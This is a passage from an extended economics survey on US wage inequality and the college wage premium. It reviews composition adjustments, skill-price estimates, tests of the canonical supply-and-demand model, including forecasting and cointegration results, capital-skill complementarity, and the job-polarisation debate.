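The answer also depends on which workers are counted. Much of the early research followed full-time men, but men who work full time all year are only about a third of the people who work during a year. Card and DiNardo preferred to use all workers' hourly wages, weighted by hours worked. In the March data, this roughly halves the growth of the standard deviation in the 1980s, partly because women were catching up with men. Card and DiNardo saw the difference as a puzzle for the skill-biased account, since a rising reward for skill should widen inequality most in the group with the most varied skills.

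The treatment of imputed earnings seems to make little difference to the main results. When someone will not state their earnings, the Census Bureau imputes them from the pay of a respondent with similar characteristics. Card and DiNardo kept imputed earnings because the markers that identify them are missing or wrong in some years. Dropping them where possible did not change the main trends. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, dropped imputed earnings and estimated pay above the cap. Their main results, which run to 2023, were much the same under other choices. The choice between weekly and hourly pay has mattered more since 2020, when the two measures began to give different results for the college premium.

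### When the workforce changes and pay does not

Accurate wages would still leave a problem of interpretation. Following earlier work, Lemieux writes the part of a worker's log wage that age and schooling do not explain as p·e + ν. Here e is the worker's unrecorded skill, p is the price employers pay for it, and ν is measurement error. The residual variance is then

Var(residual) = p² · Var(e) + Var(ν)

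In an influential 1993 study, Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce attributed all the growth of residual inequality to p, the price of unobserved skill, as the skill-price version of the theory requires. But Var(e), the variance of that skill, also grows if the workforce shifts towards groups whose members differ more from one another.

Wages vary more among older and better-educated workers. In the monthly survey, the residual variance was around 0.10 among male high-school dropouts in their first ten years of work and around 0.40 among men with postgraduate degrees and more than thirty years of experience. People accumulate different amounts of training as they age, and employers gradually find out who is good at the job. Universities may also vary more in quality than high schools.

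An invented example shows how residual inequality can rise as a workforce becomes older and more educated, even if pay rates stay the same. Suppose a country has 80 young high-school workers and 20 older graduates. Half of the high-school workers earn $18 an hour and half earn $22, so each is $2 away from the group's average of $20. Half of the graduates earn $30 and half earn $50, so each is $10 away from the group's average of $40. The average distance between a worker's pay and their group's average, a simple measure of residual inequality, is 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $10 = $3.60. A generation later, there are 50 workers in each group and the pay rates have not changed. The average distance is now 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $10 = $6, so residual inequality has risen by two-thirds.

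Reweighting removes this composition effect. In the later year, each young worker counts as 80/50 = 1.6 workers and each older graduate as 20/50 = 0.4. This restores the original mix, and the average distance returns to $3.60.

Now suppose that graduates' pay has also spread out, to $28 and $52. Each graduate is now $12 from the graduate average, so the later figure is $7, a rise of $3.40. With the original mix it would be 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $12 = $4, so only $0.40 of the rise reflects a change in pay. It is equally valid to apply the later mix to both years, which gives $6 before and $7 after, a change of $1. This change is larger because the later mix gives more weight to graduates, the only group whose pay has changed.

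Real data contain too many combinations of age and schooling, some with almost no workers, to adjust each group separately. Lemieux instead pooled the workers of 1973 with those of a later year and estimated P, the probability that a person of a given age and education came from the later year. He then multiplied each later worker's weight by (1 − P)/P. In the invented example, this gives the same 1.6 and 0.4.

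He found that changes in the mix of workers accounted for most of the growth. Dividing men into twenty groups by education and experience, he estimated that their residual wage variance rose by 0.041 between 1973–75 and 2000–02, but by only 0.012 with the mix held at its 1973–75 level. For women, the figures were 0.047 and 0.012. Rising education mattered much more than ageing. In the 1970s, the two effects offset each other because the workforce became better educated while many young people joined it.

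Lemieux's result depends on the base year. For 1973–2003, composition accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in men's residual variance if he holds the mix of workers as it was in 1973, and about half if he uses the 2003 mix. For women, the share falls to about a third with the 2003 mix. With either mix, all the remaining growth came in the 1980s. With the 2003 mix, men's residual variance rose by 0.034 between 1979 and 1989 and fell by 0.009 over the other years combined. Lemieux concluded that a rising return to unrecorded skill explains at most a quarter of the growth in overall wage inequality.

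This finding resolves the old puzzle of why residual inequality seemed to rise through the 1970s while the college premium was falling, if technology was driving both. In Lemieux's figures, they rose together in the 1980s. The finding also makes the skill-biased account harder to defend, because technology would have to have favoured skilled workers in that decade and unskilled workers in the decades before and after.

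Autor, Katz and Kearney repeated the exercise with the monthly survey and the same method, but extended it to 2005 and looked at the two halves of the distribution separately. Among men, the residual 90/50 gap grew by 4.4 log points between 1973 and 1989 and by 4.0 between 1989 and 2005. At least 65 per cent of the growth remained when they fixed the mix of workers at its 1973, 1989 or 2005 level. The residual 50/10 gap grew by 5.7 log points in the earlier period and shrank by 1.3 in the later one. With a fixed mix it would have shrunk by between 3.5 and 7.1 in the later period, so changes in the workforce offset much of the narrowing in the lower half.

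Autor, Katz and Kearney's results explain how Lemieux could attribute all the growth in residual inequality after 1988 to composition. The residual 90/10 gap rose by only 2.8 log points between 1989 and 2005, because the widening at the top and the narrowing at the bottom largely cancelled out. A modest composition effect is enough to account for this small net change, but not for the widening or the narrowing, which were both larger. They also found that composition contributed almost nothing to the growing gap in the upper half of the overall wage distribution.

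The two sides disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Lemieux found that when the composition of the workforce is held constant, only the upper half of the residual wage distribution widened, and that the variance grew mainly among college graduates. This seriously weakens the case for a general rise in the price of skill, which should have widened both halves. But the long rise in inequality above the median appears in both surveys and remains after the adjustment for composition.

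All of this assumes that pay within each group does not depend on the group's size. In the canonical model it does, because more graduates mean lower pay for graduates. Autor, Katz and Kearney called the assumption "economically unappealing" and used it only to test Lemieux's conclusions by his own method. Reweighting also assumes that the spread of unrecorded skill within each group stays the same, but a degree may mean something different once many more people hold one.

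### A wage is not the price of skill

Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021) study a related problem in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*. An hourly wage is the price of a unit of skill multiplied by the number of units the worker supplies per hour. Suppose young graduates used to earn $40 an hour by supplying 2 units at $20 each, and now earn $44. Employers may be paying $22 a unit, or today's graduates may be supplying 2.2 units at the old price. The canonical model is about the price. Katz and Murphy measured it with fixed-mix wage averages, as most later researchers have, and so assumed that a male graduate aged 30 to 35 supplied as much skill in 2000 as in the 1960s. That may be wrong if colleges have become more or less selective, or if people now learn more or less at work.

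To separate the price of skill from its quantity, Bowlus and colleagues use the wages of older workers. Young workers' pay rises partly because they are still learning. People near the end of their careers have little reason to invest in new skills, so if their hourly pay changes from one year to the next, the price of skill has probably changed. Suppose graduates born in the same year earn $40 an hour at 54 and $40.80 at 55. This implies that the price of graduate skill rose by 2 per cent. If 55-year-old graduates that year earned 3 per cent more than 55-year-old graduates the year before, the remaining 1 per cent or so reflects greater skill in the younger cohort. Dividing graduates' total pay by the price then gives the quantity of graduate skill in the economy.

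When Bowlus and colleagues re-estimated the canonical model with these prices and quantities, they found that much of the rise in the college premium reflected growth in the skills of graduates relative to other workers. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution between college and high-school labour were notably higher than the earlier range of 1.4 to 1.8, and they found a smaller role for technology.

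On Katz and Murphy's estimates, technology has to add 3.3 log points a year for the college wage premium to rise by 0.5 log points a year while the relative supply of college graduates grows by 4 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution were 3, a value chosen only for illustration, technology would need to add only 1.8. It would need to add even less if part of the 0.5-point rise reflected extra skill rather than a higher price for skill.

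Bowlus and colleagues can also use the new measures to explain why the college premium rose mainly among the young. Card and Lemieux's explanation assumes that younger and older graduates are imperfect substitutes. Bowlus and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they can attribute the pattern to differences between generations in how much more skill graduates had than other workers.

Their first estimates still implied that skill-biased change slowed in the 1990s, which is odd because computers spread so fast in that decade. They suspected that the problem was the smooth trend economists use to represent technology, so they tried two replacements. One allowed the demand for skill to jump or change pace in each recession, when firms may find it cheapest to re-equip. The other tied demand to investment in information-processing equipment as a share of national output. Neither showed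 a slowdown in the 1990s, though the recession version showed one after 2001 that lasted less than a decade. The investment version is more persuasive because it uses a measure of technology that doesn't come from the wage data, while a trend that can bend at every recession can fit almost any pattern in wages. Card and DiNardo had complained that the theory lacked such a measure.

The method's weak point is its assumption that workers in their fifties keep the skills they had. If computers made some of what older graduates knew obsolete, their pay would have fallen behind the true price of graduate skill, and the method would understate the role of technology. The pay gap between graduates and other workers clearly widened, since the increase appears in both surveys, with or without capped and imputed earnings. But how much of that increase technology has to explain depends partly on whether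 the assumption holds.

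## Can the supply-and-demand model of the college premium be tested?

Bowlus and colleagues use the same surveys and the same canonical model as the economists they criticise, but reach very different estimates of technology's effect on the college premium. They can disagree this much because nobody observes the demand for skill. Economists infer it from the wages it is meant to explain, so critics have long suspected that the theory cannot be proved wrong.

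### The charge of tautology

Card and DiNardo asked whether the theory was "technology or tautology". Their complaint was that an economist can report skill-biased change whenever relative wages fail to move in the opposite direction to relative supply. Rearranging the premium equation shows why:

D = σ · ln(wₕ/wₗ) + ln(H/L)

Given a value for the elasticity σ, this formula turns any wages into a figure for demand. Autor and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.62. Between 1939 and 1979 the premium fell by about 0.22 log points a year while relative supply grew by 3.1, so demand must have grown by 1.62 × (−0.22) + 3.1, or about 2.7 a year. After 1979 the premium rose by 0.72 a year and relative supply by 2.13, which puts demand growth at about 3.3.

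If the premium had fallen by 0.72 a year after 1979, the same calculation would give demand growth of about 1.0, and an economist could report that technology had become less skill-biased. Any path of the premium would be consistent with this accounting.

Economists still use the supply-and-demand model. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises a paper which finds that the log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, and that standard accounting therefore implies an unprecedented drop in the relative demand for college labour. That may well be right, but the accounting cannot show what caused the drop, because the estimate would also include the effects of any changes in unions or pay norms over the same years. The researchers had to look for separate evidence, in this case whether wage growth slowed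 most in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The inference also assumes competitive labour markets. *Can supply create its own demand?* describes reasonable models in which a larger supply of one group raises that group's relative pay and employment. For example, firms could design more jobs for graduates once graduates are easy to find. If graduates' pay and numbers both rose, that would then not prove that something other than supply had shifted demand.

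The charge of tautology applies more to the accounting than to Katz and Murphy's regression. They assumed that demand grew along a straight line, and a premium far from what that trend and the supply of graduates predict could refute the assumption. The model is testable only if economists fix the shape of the demand trend before they look at wages and don't change it whenever the premium changes course.

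### The forecasting record

*Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, by the economic historian Joseph Francis (2026), traces how economists responded each time the premium changed course. Francis rebuilt the data of Autor and colleagues, extended them to 2023, and tested three versions of the model, each on years its authors had not used to estimate it. He gave each version the actual supply of graduates in those years, so wrong guesses about college attendance cannot explain bad forecasts.

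The 1992 equation, estimated on data from 1963–87, predicted that the premium would rise sharply after 1992 because the supply of graduates was growing slowly, but the premium rose much less. In 2008 Autor, Katz and Kearney attributed this shortfall to the slowdown in the growth of demand for graduates that had puzzled them, and they let the demand trend rise more slowly after 1992.

Adding the break changed more than the fit. Bowlus and colleagues estimated the model for several periods and trend shapes, using the usual wage and supply measures. The supply coefficient is the effect of relative supply on the log premium, and the elasticity is −1 divided by that coefficient.

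| Years | Shape of the demand trend | Supply coefficient | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–87 | Straight line | −0.63 | 1.6 |
| 1988–2008 | Straight line | +0.29 | −3.5 |
| 1963–2008 | Straight line | −0.34 | 3.0 |
| 1963–2008 | Line that bends after 1992 | −0.65 | 1.5 |
| 1963–2008 | Cubic curve | −0.56 | 1.8 |
| 1963–2017 | Cubic curve | −0.45 | 2.2 |
| 1963–2017 | Straight line | −0.21 | 4.7 |

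A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, since it would mean that extra graduates raise graduates' relative pay. The other estimates run from 1.5 to 4.7. With a linear demand trend over the longer periods, the regression can fit both slow supply growth and a slowly rising premium only if supply has little effect on the premium. Letting the trend's slope change in 1992 attributes the premium's slowdown to demand instead, and the estimated elasticity returns to its old value. The choice matters for policy because a 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the premium by more than 6 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5, but by only about 2 per cent if it is 4.7.

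Goldin and Katz's 2008 book extended the series back to 1914, using national censuses for 1939, 1949 and 1959 and a state census for the earliest figure. Autor, Katz and Kearney's equation fits those early years badly. Goldin and Katz's preferred version therefore has another break in 1959 and a separate adjustment for 1949. Francis calculates that this version implies demand for graduates grew by 1.5 per cent a year before 1959, 4.4 per cent a year from 1959 to 1992, and 3.0 per cent a year after that.

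This conflicts with the book's own argument that technology's bias towards skill changed little over the century. The Council of Economic Advisers repeated that argument to American policymakers in 2014, citing Goldin and Katz for a constant increase in demand.

Goldin and Katz made the 1949 adjustment because they thought unions and wartime wage-setting had compressed wages in the 1940s by more than supply and demand could have. This is consistent with the framework of supply, demand and institutions in their 2007 working paper, *The Race Between Education and Technology*, which preceded the book. But if institutions could move the premium in the 1940s, they could also have moved it in the 1980s, and the equation has no adjustment for that decade. Goldin and Katz gave no reason for the break in 1959.

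The table gives Francis's results for the three forecasts.

| Version of the model | Years used to estimate it | Years predicted | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Murphy (1992) | 1963–87 | 1988–2005 | −1.83 |
| Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) | 1963–2005 | 1914, 1939, 1949 and 1959 | −13.46 |
| Goldin and Katz (2008) | 1914–2005 | 2006–23 | −43.71 |

R² measures how much of the variation in a series an equation accounts for. It usually lies between 0 and 1, but out of sample it can be negative. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared forecast errors to the sum of the squared differences between the actual values and their average. A negative value means that the forecast was worse than assuming the average for every year.

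Suppose that the log premium is 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 in three successive years and that a model predicts 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74. The squared errors sum to 0.0140, and the squared distances from the average premium of 0.62 sum to 0.0008, so R² is 1 − 17.5, or −16.5. The model was never off by more than 0.10, but R² is very low because the premium hardly moved.

This is partly why the last figure in the table is so extreme. The premium was almost flat after 2005, while the model predicted a surge. The typical error was nearly seven times the premium's standard deviation in those years, compared with 1.7 times in the test of the 1992 equation.

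The benchmark is also a little unfair, since nobody in 2005 knew what the average would be over the following 18 years. But a forecaster who had assumed no change would have done almost as well as the average, and much better than the model. The forecast back to 1914 is the least informative of the three, because it covers only four dates and extends a line fitted to 43 recent years back over half a century. Francis found its failure statistically unsurprising, but he counted it against the theory because the line is supposed to represent steady growth in demand.

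Each version of the model fitted its own period closely, and the equations with breaks account for about 95 per cent of the variation in the college premium. But the usual significance tests assume that the researcher chose the equation before seeing how well it fitted. When researchers revise an equation until it fits, which the economist Edward Leamer called specification searching, these tests make the result look more certain than it is.

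Francis also measured how much each part of Goldin and Katz's preferred equation contributed to its fit. He used a Shapley decomposition, which averages what each variable adds to the R² over every order in which the variables can be added. Relative supply accounted for about 15 per cent of the variance, with a confidence interval of 12 to 22 per cent. The trend and its breaks accounted for about 80 per cent.

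Autor and colleagues attributed 62 per cent of the turnaround in the premium after 1979 to supply, but they measured something different. Francis divided up the variation over the whole period, whereas Autor and colleagues compared two average growth rates and took the elasticity as given. Their result depends heavily on that elasticity. With their growth rates and an elasticity of 5, slower supply growth would account for only about a fifth of the turnaround.

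### Series that drift together

The choice of breaks is not the only reason to doubt that estimate. Suppose two people in different cities each toss a coin once a year for 60 years, adding a dollar to a running total for heads and subtracting one for tails. The two totals are unrelated, but each drifts in long swings because every year starts from the previous year's total, and these swings often happen to line up. A regression of one total on the other will then often show a strong relationship, because the standard formulas treat the 60 totals as 60 separate pieces of evidence. The econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold named this problem spurious regression in 1974, and it is now a standard topic in econometrics courses, as in Economics Network's *Cointegration and spurious regression*.

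A series like the running total has a unit root, which means that a push up or down in one year changes its level permanently. Two such series can still be related. The price of gold moves unpredictably in both London and New York, but traders keep the two prices close together by buying in the cheaper city and selling in the other. Economists call such series cointegrated, and a regression of one on the other is then informative. In the canonical model, cointegration would mean that the premium can move away from the level that supply and the demand trend imply, but always returns to it.

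The usual test for a unit root checks for this tendency to return. It rules out a unit root only if the test statistic falls below a critical value, usually around −3.5. For 1963–87, the period Katz and Murphy studied, Francis found statistics of −1.59 for the premium and −1.36 for relative supply, against a critical value of −3.6. For the gap between the premium and the regression's prediction, the statistic was −2.52, against a critical value of −4.18, so he found no evidence of cointegration either.

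The longer series for 1963–2023 gave similar results. The test statistics were −1.18 for the premium and −1.23 for supply, against a critical value of −3.45, and −1.11 for the gap, against a critical value of −3.63. A test that allowed the relationship to shift once, at the best-fitting date, placed the shift in 1999 and still found no cointegration. One test did suggest that relative supply has no unit root if its trend bends in 1981. Joseph Richardson, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, had already raised the problem in a 2025 working paper, *Unpacking Skill Supply and Wages*. He tested the data of Autor and colleagues for 1963–2017 and argued that the regression may be spurious. Francis's results largely agree with his.

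Tests like these have low power, so they often miss a relationship that exists. If the premium closed 10 per cent of the gap each year, half of it would remain after six or seven years. Sixty annual observations contain only a few such slow adjustments, and a gap that closes this slowly is hard to distinguish from one that never closes. Failing to find cointegration is therefore weak evidence that there is none, which is a reason to discount most of the results.

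It does not explain away every result. One test started from the opposite assumption, that the series are cointegrated, and rejected it. But that test allowed only a linear demand trend, which Autor, Katz and Kearney had already abandoned.

The most informative result comes from a simpler method, in which Francis regressed the annual change in the premium on the annual change in supply. This tests the year-to-year version of Katz and Murphy's claim that movements in the premium seemed strongly related to fluctuations in the growth of graduate supply. It also avoids the problem of drifting series, because changes do not accumulate. The supply coefficient was −0.049, with a standard error of 0.084, whereas Katz and Murphy's equation implies about −0.7.

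The standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.12, which excludes every estimate close to Katz and Murphy's. The interval only just includes the coefficient of about −0.19 implied by the elasticity of about 5 that Bowlus and colleagues favour.

However, the test may understate the effect of supply for two reasons. First, the relative supply of graduates changes by only a few per cent a year, so a large part of the measured annual change is sampling error in the survey, which biases the coefficient towards zero. Second, employers may take years to adjust pay to a larger supply of graduates. Adding the previous year's changes did not improve the model, but one extra year may be too few.

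To allow for slow adjustment, Francis estimated an equation that separates long-run from short-run effects. He found no significant return to a long-run relationship, and the long-run supply coefficients were positive but mostly too imprecise to be informative. He also re-estimated the original equation, correcting for errors that carry over from one year to the next. The supply coefficient was between −0.04 and −0.05 in the versions with a demand trend. In the version without a trend it was positive and statistically significant, which Francis took as a direct contradiction of the model. That conclusion is too strong, because the model allows the premium and supply to rise together when demand is growing, and the version without a trend doesn't account for demand growth. The evidence against Katz and Murphy's elasticity comes from the versions with a trend.

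### One production function for a whole economy

Some objections concern the canonical model's production function, which treats the economy as a single factory that combines two kinds of labour. Henry Phelps Brown argued in 1957 that the close fit of such functions proves little. The value of output equals wages plus profits by definition. If labour's share of income stays roughly constant, this identity takes the same form as a Cobb–Douglas function, the most common production function, and a regression only recovers the share. Franklin Fisher later showed that a production function for the whole economy is valid only under very unrealistic conditions, such as every firm having the same technology and employing workers in the same proportions. In his simulations, the functions fitted well even when those conditions did not hold.

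Phelps Brown's point does not carry over directly, because Katz and Murphy explained relative wages, not output. But an identity also links the variables in their equation. The total pay of graduates divided by the total pay of other workers equals the premium multiplied by relative supply. If that ratio of pay bills rose along a straight line for any reason, the regression would return a supply coefficient of exactly −1, even if employers' ability to substitute workers had nothing to do with it.

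Fisher's point is more damaging. If firms differ, the economy's elasticity of substitution reflects both the choices of individual firms and shifts of business between them, so it need not stay constant for a century. This helps explain why the estimates change, and it makes a single elasticity a poor basis for predicting the effects of more college places.

### Breaks, states and cohorts

Katz and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply to Francis or Richardson. Their earlier work suggests they might answer that economic theory does not require demand to grow along a straight line, and that wars and computers could well have changed the pace. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the framework "needs to be augmented" for recent decades, and Bengali and colleagues later let the parameters of the production function change over time.

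If economists add a break after seeing the premium, that break cannot also count as evidence for the model. A critic in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (2025) argues that the flat premium since 2000 would require either a glut of skilled labour or a technological slowdown, and that neither has been seen. Economists can meet this objection by finding a cause for the break outside the wage data. In the model of *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025), educated workers adapt better to new technologies, which arrive faster from the 1970s and more slowly in the 2000s. The model's college premium rises by 25 log points between 1980 and 2010 and then flattens. Whether this counts as a test depends on how well economists can measure the arrival of new technologies without looking at wages.

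Evidence that does not rest on one national time series is a stronger defence of the model. The findings of Card and Lemieux on American generations and of Goos on Britain's university expansion do not depend on whether the American premium and the American supply of graduates happened to trend together after 1963. Vogel (2022), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions*, estimated a version of the model with a minimum wage separately from national and state data. Such comparisons support the claim that a larger supply of graduates lowers their relative pay. They are much weaker evidence that technology caused the growth in demand for graduates, because a comparison between generations or states in the same year leaves out whatever affected all of them.

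The size of the elasticity is also unsettled. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought* is a meta-analysis of 729 estimates from 76 studies. It concludes that researchers underreport statistically insignificant estimates and that errors in measuring supply exaggerate the elasticity. These errors shrink the supply coefficient, and the elasticity is the inverse of that coefficient. After correcting for both problems, the meta-analysis puts the American elasticity at 0.6 to 0.9. Bowlus and colleagues corrected for a different measurement problem, the changing skill of graduates, and got about 5.

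With Autor and colleagues' growth rates, an elasticity below 0.9 would mean that slower growth in schooling accounts for more than the entire turnaround in the premium after 1979, and that demand for graduates grew more slowly than before. An elasticity below 1 would also reverse the effect of technology in the basic model.

### Measuring the machines

The most direct way to avoid the tautology is to replace the trend with something economists can measure. Per Krusell, Lee Ohanian, José-Víctor Ríos-Rull and Giovanni Violante did this in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (2000). They observed that equipment, such as computers and machine tools, had become much cheaper, adjusted for quality, and that firms had bought far more of it. If equipment replaces less educated workers more easily than it replaces graduates, which economists call capital-skill complementarity, then adding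 more equipment raises the college premium.

Krusell and his co-authors estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.67 between equipment and less educated labour, and of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour. With these values, their production function gives approximately

growth of premium = −0.60 × growth of H/L + 0.90 × s × growth of K/H

Here K is the stock of equipment, and s is the share of equipment in the combined income of equipment and skilled labour. The first term is the effect of supply, with almost the same coefficient as in Katz and Murphy's work. The second replaces their trend. In an invented example, s is 0.3 and relative supply grows by 3 per cent a year. If equipment per graduate grows by 8 per cent a year, the premium rises by −1.8 + 2.2, or about 0.4 log points a year. If equipment per graduate grows by 5 per cent, the premium falls by about 0.45 log points a year.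 The equation therefore predicts the change in the premium each year without a free term for unexplained demand. Krusell and his co-authors found that measured quantities of equipment and labour could account for most of the variation in the American premium over about 30 years.

*ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019) applied the approach to many rich countries, using information and communications equipment as the measure of technology. Including several countries gives the estimates more variation than American history alone. Such equipment was again much harder to substitute for skilled labour than for unskilled labour, and the effect was large enough to account for the rise in the premium in most of the countries. The study also found that extra graduates lower the premium by more when capital-skill complementarity is present. This follows from the formula: in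 the invented example, 1 per cent more graduates lowers the premium by 0.60 because graduates are less scarce, and by another 0.27 because each has less equipment to work with.

This approach is less open to the charge of tautology than any of the adjusted trends, because the equipment data could have contradicted it. Francis's criticism still partly applies. A stock of equipment that grows steadily for decades is close to a trend, so a regression on it can be spurious for the same reason.

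The information-technology investment that Bowlus and colleagues used is a harder test because it did not grow steadily. It rose quickly in the 1990s as a share of national output, fell sharply after 2000 and began to recover around 2010, and their estimated price of graduate skill followed a similar path. A simple version of their model, in which demand depends on a trend and this one measure of investment, accounts for 66 per cent of the variation in the price. A more flexible version, which treats computers and software separately, accounts for 83 per cent. But its coefficients imply that further spending on software reduces the demand for graduates once software spending exceeds about 1.1 per cent of national output, a level that American firms passed long ago. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which new technology steadily favours educated workers.

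## Does the routine-task account explain wages any better?

The canonical model sorts workers into two groups, so it cannot represent a machine that replaces a clerk, helps the manager and makes no difference to the cleaner. That became a serious limitation in the 1990s, when the 90/50 gap kept growing while the 50/10 gap stopped growing or shrank. Many economists began to ask which tasks a technology can do rather than which workers it favours.

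*A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) points out that technological progress should never reduce anyone's pay in the canonical model, so the fall in less educated men's real wages was another reason to change the model. The task approach builds a full model around the variant Card and DiNardo had described, in which robots take over unskilled work.

### From skills to tasks

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the routine-task account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers can do a task if a programmer can write down the rules for it. They called such tasks routine, even when people need training to do them, as in bookkeeping. Computers replace workers in routine tasks but help managers, lawyers and doctors, whose abstract tasks involve solving problems and persuading people. Computers had little effect on cooks and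 cleaners, whose manual tasks need eyes, hands and common sense.

Using official descriptions of occupations, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster. They estimated that their model could explain about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations.

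Much routine work was in offices and factories that paid middling wages, so the theory predicts job polarisation, meaning that high-paid and low-paid occupations gain shares of employment at the expense of middle-paid ones. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor formalised the argument in 2011. In their model employers give each task to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply, and every task receives the same share of total spending. A group's total pay is therefore its share of the tasks times the value of output, and its wage is

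w = s · Y / N

where s is the group's share of tasks, Y is output and N is the number of workers in the group. In an invented economy, 100 workers produce $2,000 of output an hour. Machines then take over a quarter of the middle group's tasks, and output rises by 5 per cent to $2,100.

| Group | Workers | Share of tasks before | Hourly pay before | Share of tasks after | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
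| Low-skilled | 40 | 20% | $10.00 | 20% | $10.50 |
| Middle-skilled | 40 | 40% | $20.00 | 30% | $15.75 |
| High-skilled | 20 | 40% | $40.00 | 40% | $42.00 |

The owners of the machines receive the other 10 per cent of output. Middle pay falls by 21 per cent even though the economy produces more, and output would have to rise by a third before middle pay returned to $20. The gap between high and middle pay widens while the gap between middle and low pay narrows, roughly as happened in the United States in the 1990s.

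In the example, workers keep all their old tasks except those that machines take over. In reality, displaced clerks look for other work. If they can clean offices or drive vans nearly as well as the people already doing those jobs, they will take some of those tasks, and pay at the bottom will fall too. The model therefore makes no firm prediction about the 50/10 gap, although its supporters used it to explain why that gap stopped growing.

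### Did pay follow jobs?

Job polarisation can explain inequality only if technology changes the number of jobs in each occupation, those changes alter the occupation's pay, and the changes in pay shift the overall wage distribution. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) tested these links in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, which the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published that November as *Don't Blame the Robots*. They accepted the task theorists' criticism of the canonical model, much of which Mishel and Schmitt had made in 1997, but rejected the routine-task account that the theorists proposed instead.

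Critics first pointed out that middle-paid occupations had been losing their share of American employment since the 1950s, while inequality began to rise only around 1979. Their share fell steadily from 1979 to 2007, by about 4.5 percentage points per decade. The share of blue-collar jobs fell faster in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in the 1990s. Schmitt (2013) adds that wages grew quickly at all pay levels in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, when middle-paid occupations were already losing share.

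This is a good argument against treating the shrinking middle as new, but a weaker one against the model, in which pay also depends on N. If 10 of the 40 middle-skilled workers in the example had acquired more schooling and moved up, the remaining 30 would earn $21 an hour after automation, slightly more than before. Rapid growth in schooling could have similarly protected middle pay before 1980. Mishel and colleagues agree that technology and education were in a race, but they think the two have roughly kept pace since 1979. They attribute the higher college premium to deregulation, globalisation, unemployment, weaker unions and a lower minimum wage. As with the canonical model, the open question is whether growth in the supply of skill slowed enough to matter.

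The lower half of the wage distribution is a more direct test, because the new theory had to explain the 50/10 gap. Autor and David Dorn had argued that growing demand for service workers, such as cleaners, kitchen staff and carers, raised both employment and wages at the bottom. The table shows Acemoglu and Autor's census figures for service jobs beside the wage gap.

| Period | Change in service jobs' share of employment (percentage points per decade) | 50/10 gap |
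|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +0.3 | Widened sharply, then levelled off |
| 1990s | +1.0 | Narrowed slightly |
| 2000–07 | +3.0 | Almost unchanged |

If the extra growth of 0.7 points in the 1990s was enough to stop the gap from widening, the much faster growth after 2000 should have narrowed it a great deal. But between 2000 and 2007, real wages grew by 2.6 per cent at the 10th percentile and 2.5 per cent at the median, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s*. They grew by 7.6 per cent at the 90th percentile, although high-paid occupations were not gaining employment share.

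The timing of pay growth in service occupations also doesn't fit the account. Nearly all of the growth between 1980 and 2005 came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. Most of their job growth came after 2000, when their wages were falling. Service occupations were also small, accounting for less than 13 per cent of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979.

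Mishel and colleagues' corrections weaken one of these points. The government changed its list of occupations in 1983 and 2003, which moved workers between categories without changing their jobs. When Mishel and colleagues replaced the change in each of those years with the average change in nearby years, their estimate of growth in low-paid jobs in 2000–07 was much lower. The routine-task account would therefore predict a smaller rise in wages for those jobs.

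The same correction weakened the theory more for the 1980s, when wages at the bottom fell. It showed that jobs had polarised almost as much in that decade as in the 1990s. Lefter and Sand (2011), in *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, had reached a similar result with two other ways of making the occupation codes consistent. If job growth followed a similar pattern in both decades, it cannot explain why the 50/10 gap behaved so differently. Mishel and colleagues also compared occupations and found little or no link in any decade between an occupation's employment growth and its pay growth.

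Autor conceded part of the case in 2014, in a paper for the Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole. He found that the highest-paid fifth of occupations gained no employment share between 1999 and 2007 and only a little in the next five years. He wrote that the U-shaped pattern of job growth had come to resemble "a downward ramp". But wages grew most at the top and fell in the lowest-paid tenth. The Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States* reports that Autor no longer expected polarised employment to produce polarised wages "except in tight labor markets".

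His reason was that almost anyone can do most low-paid manual jobs, so workers displaced from middle-paid jobs can move into them and hold down wages. This fits the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and service workers' pay rose. But it implies that pay at the bottom improved when it did because of the state of the labour market, not computers.

### Inequality inside occupations

The occupation may also be the wrong unit for studying wages. Economists can split the variance of log wages into two parts:

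Var(ln w) = Σ sⱼ (mⱼ − m)² + Σ sⱼ vⱼ

Here sⱼ is occupation j's share of workers, mⱼ is its average log wage, vⱼ is the variance of log wages inside it, and m is the average log wage of all workers. The first sum measures inequality between occupations, and the second measures inequality within them. Using more than 250 occupations, Mishel and colleagues found that the great majority of the growth in variance between 1979 and 2007 occurred within occupations. Differences between occupations explained a smaller share of inequality in the 2000s than before, contrary to a claim by Acemoglu and Autor.

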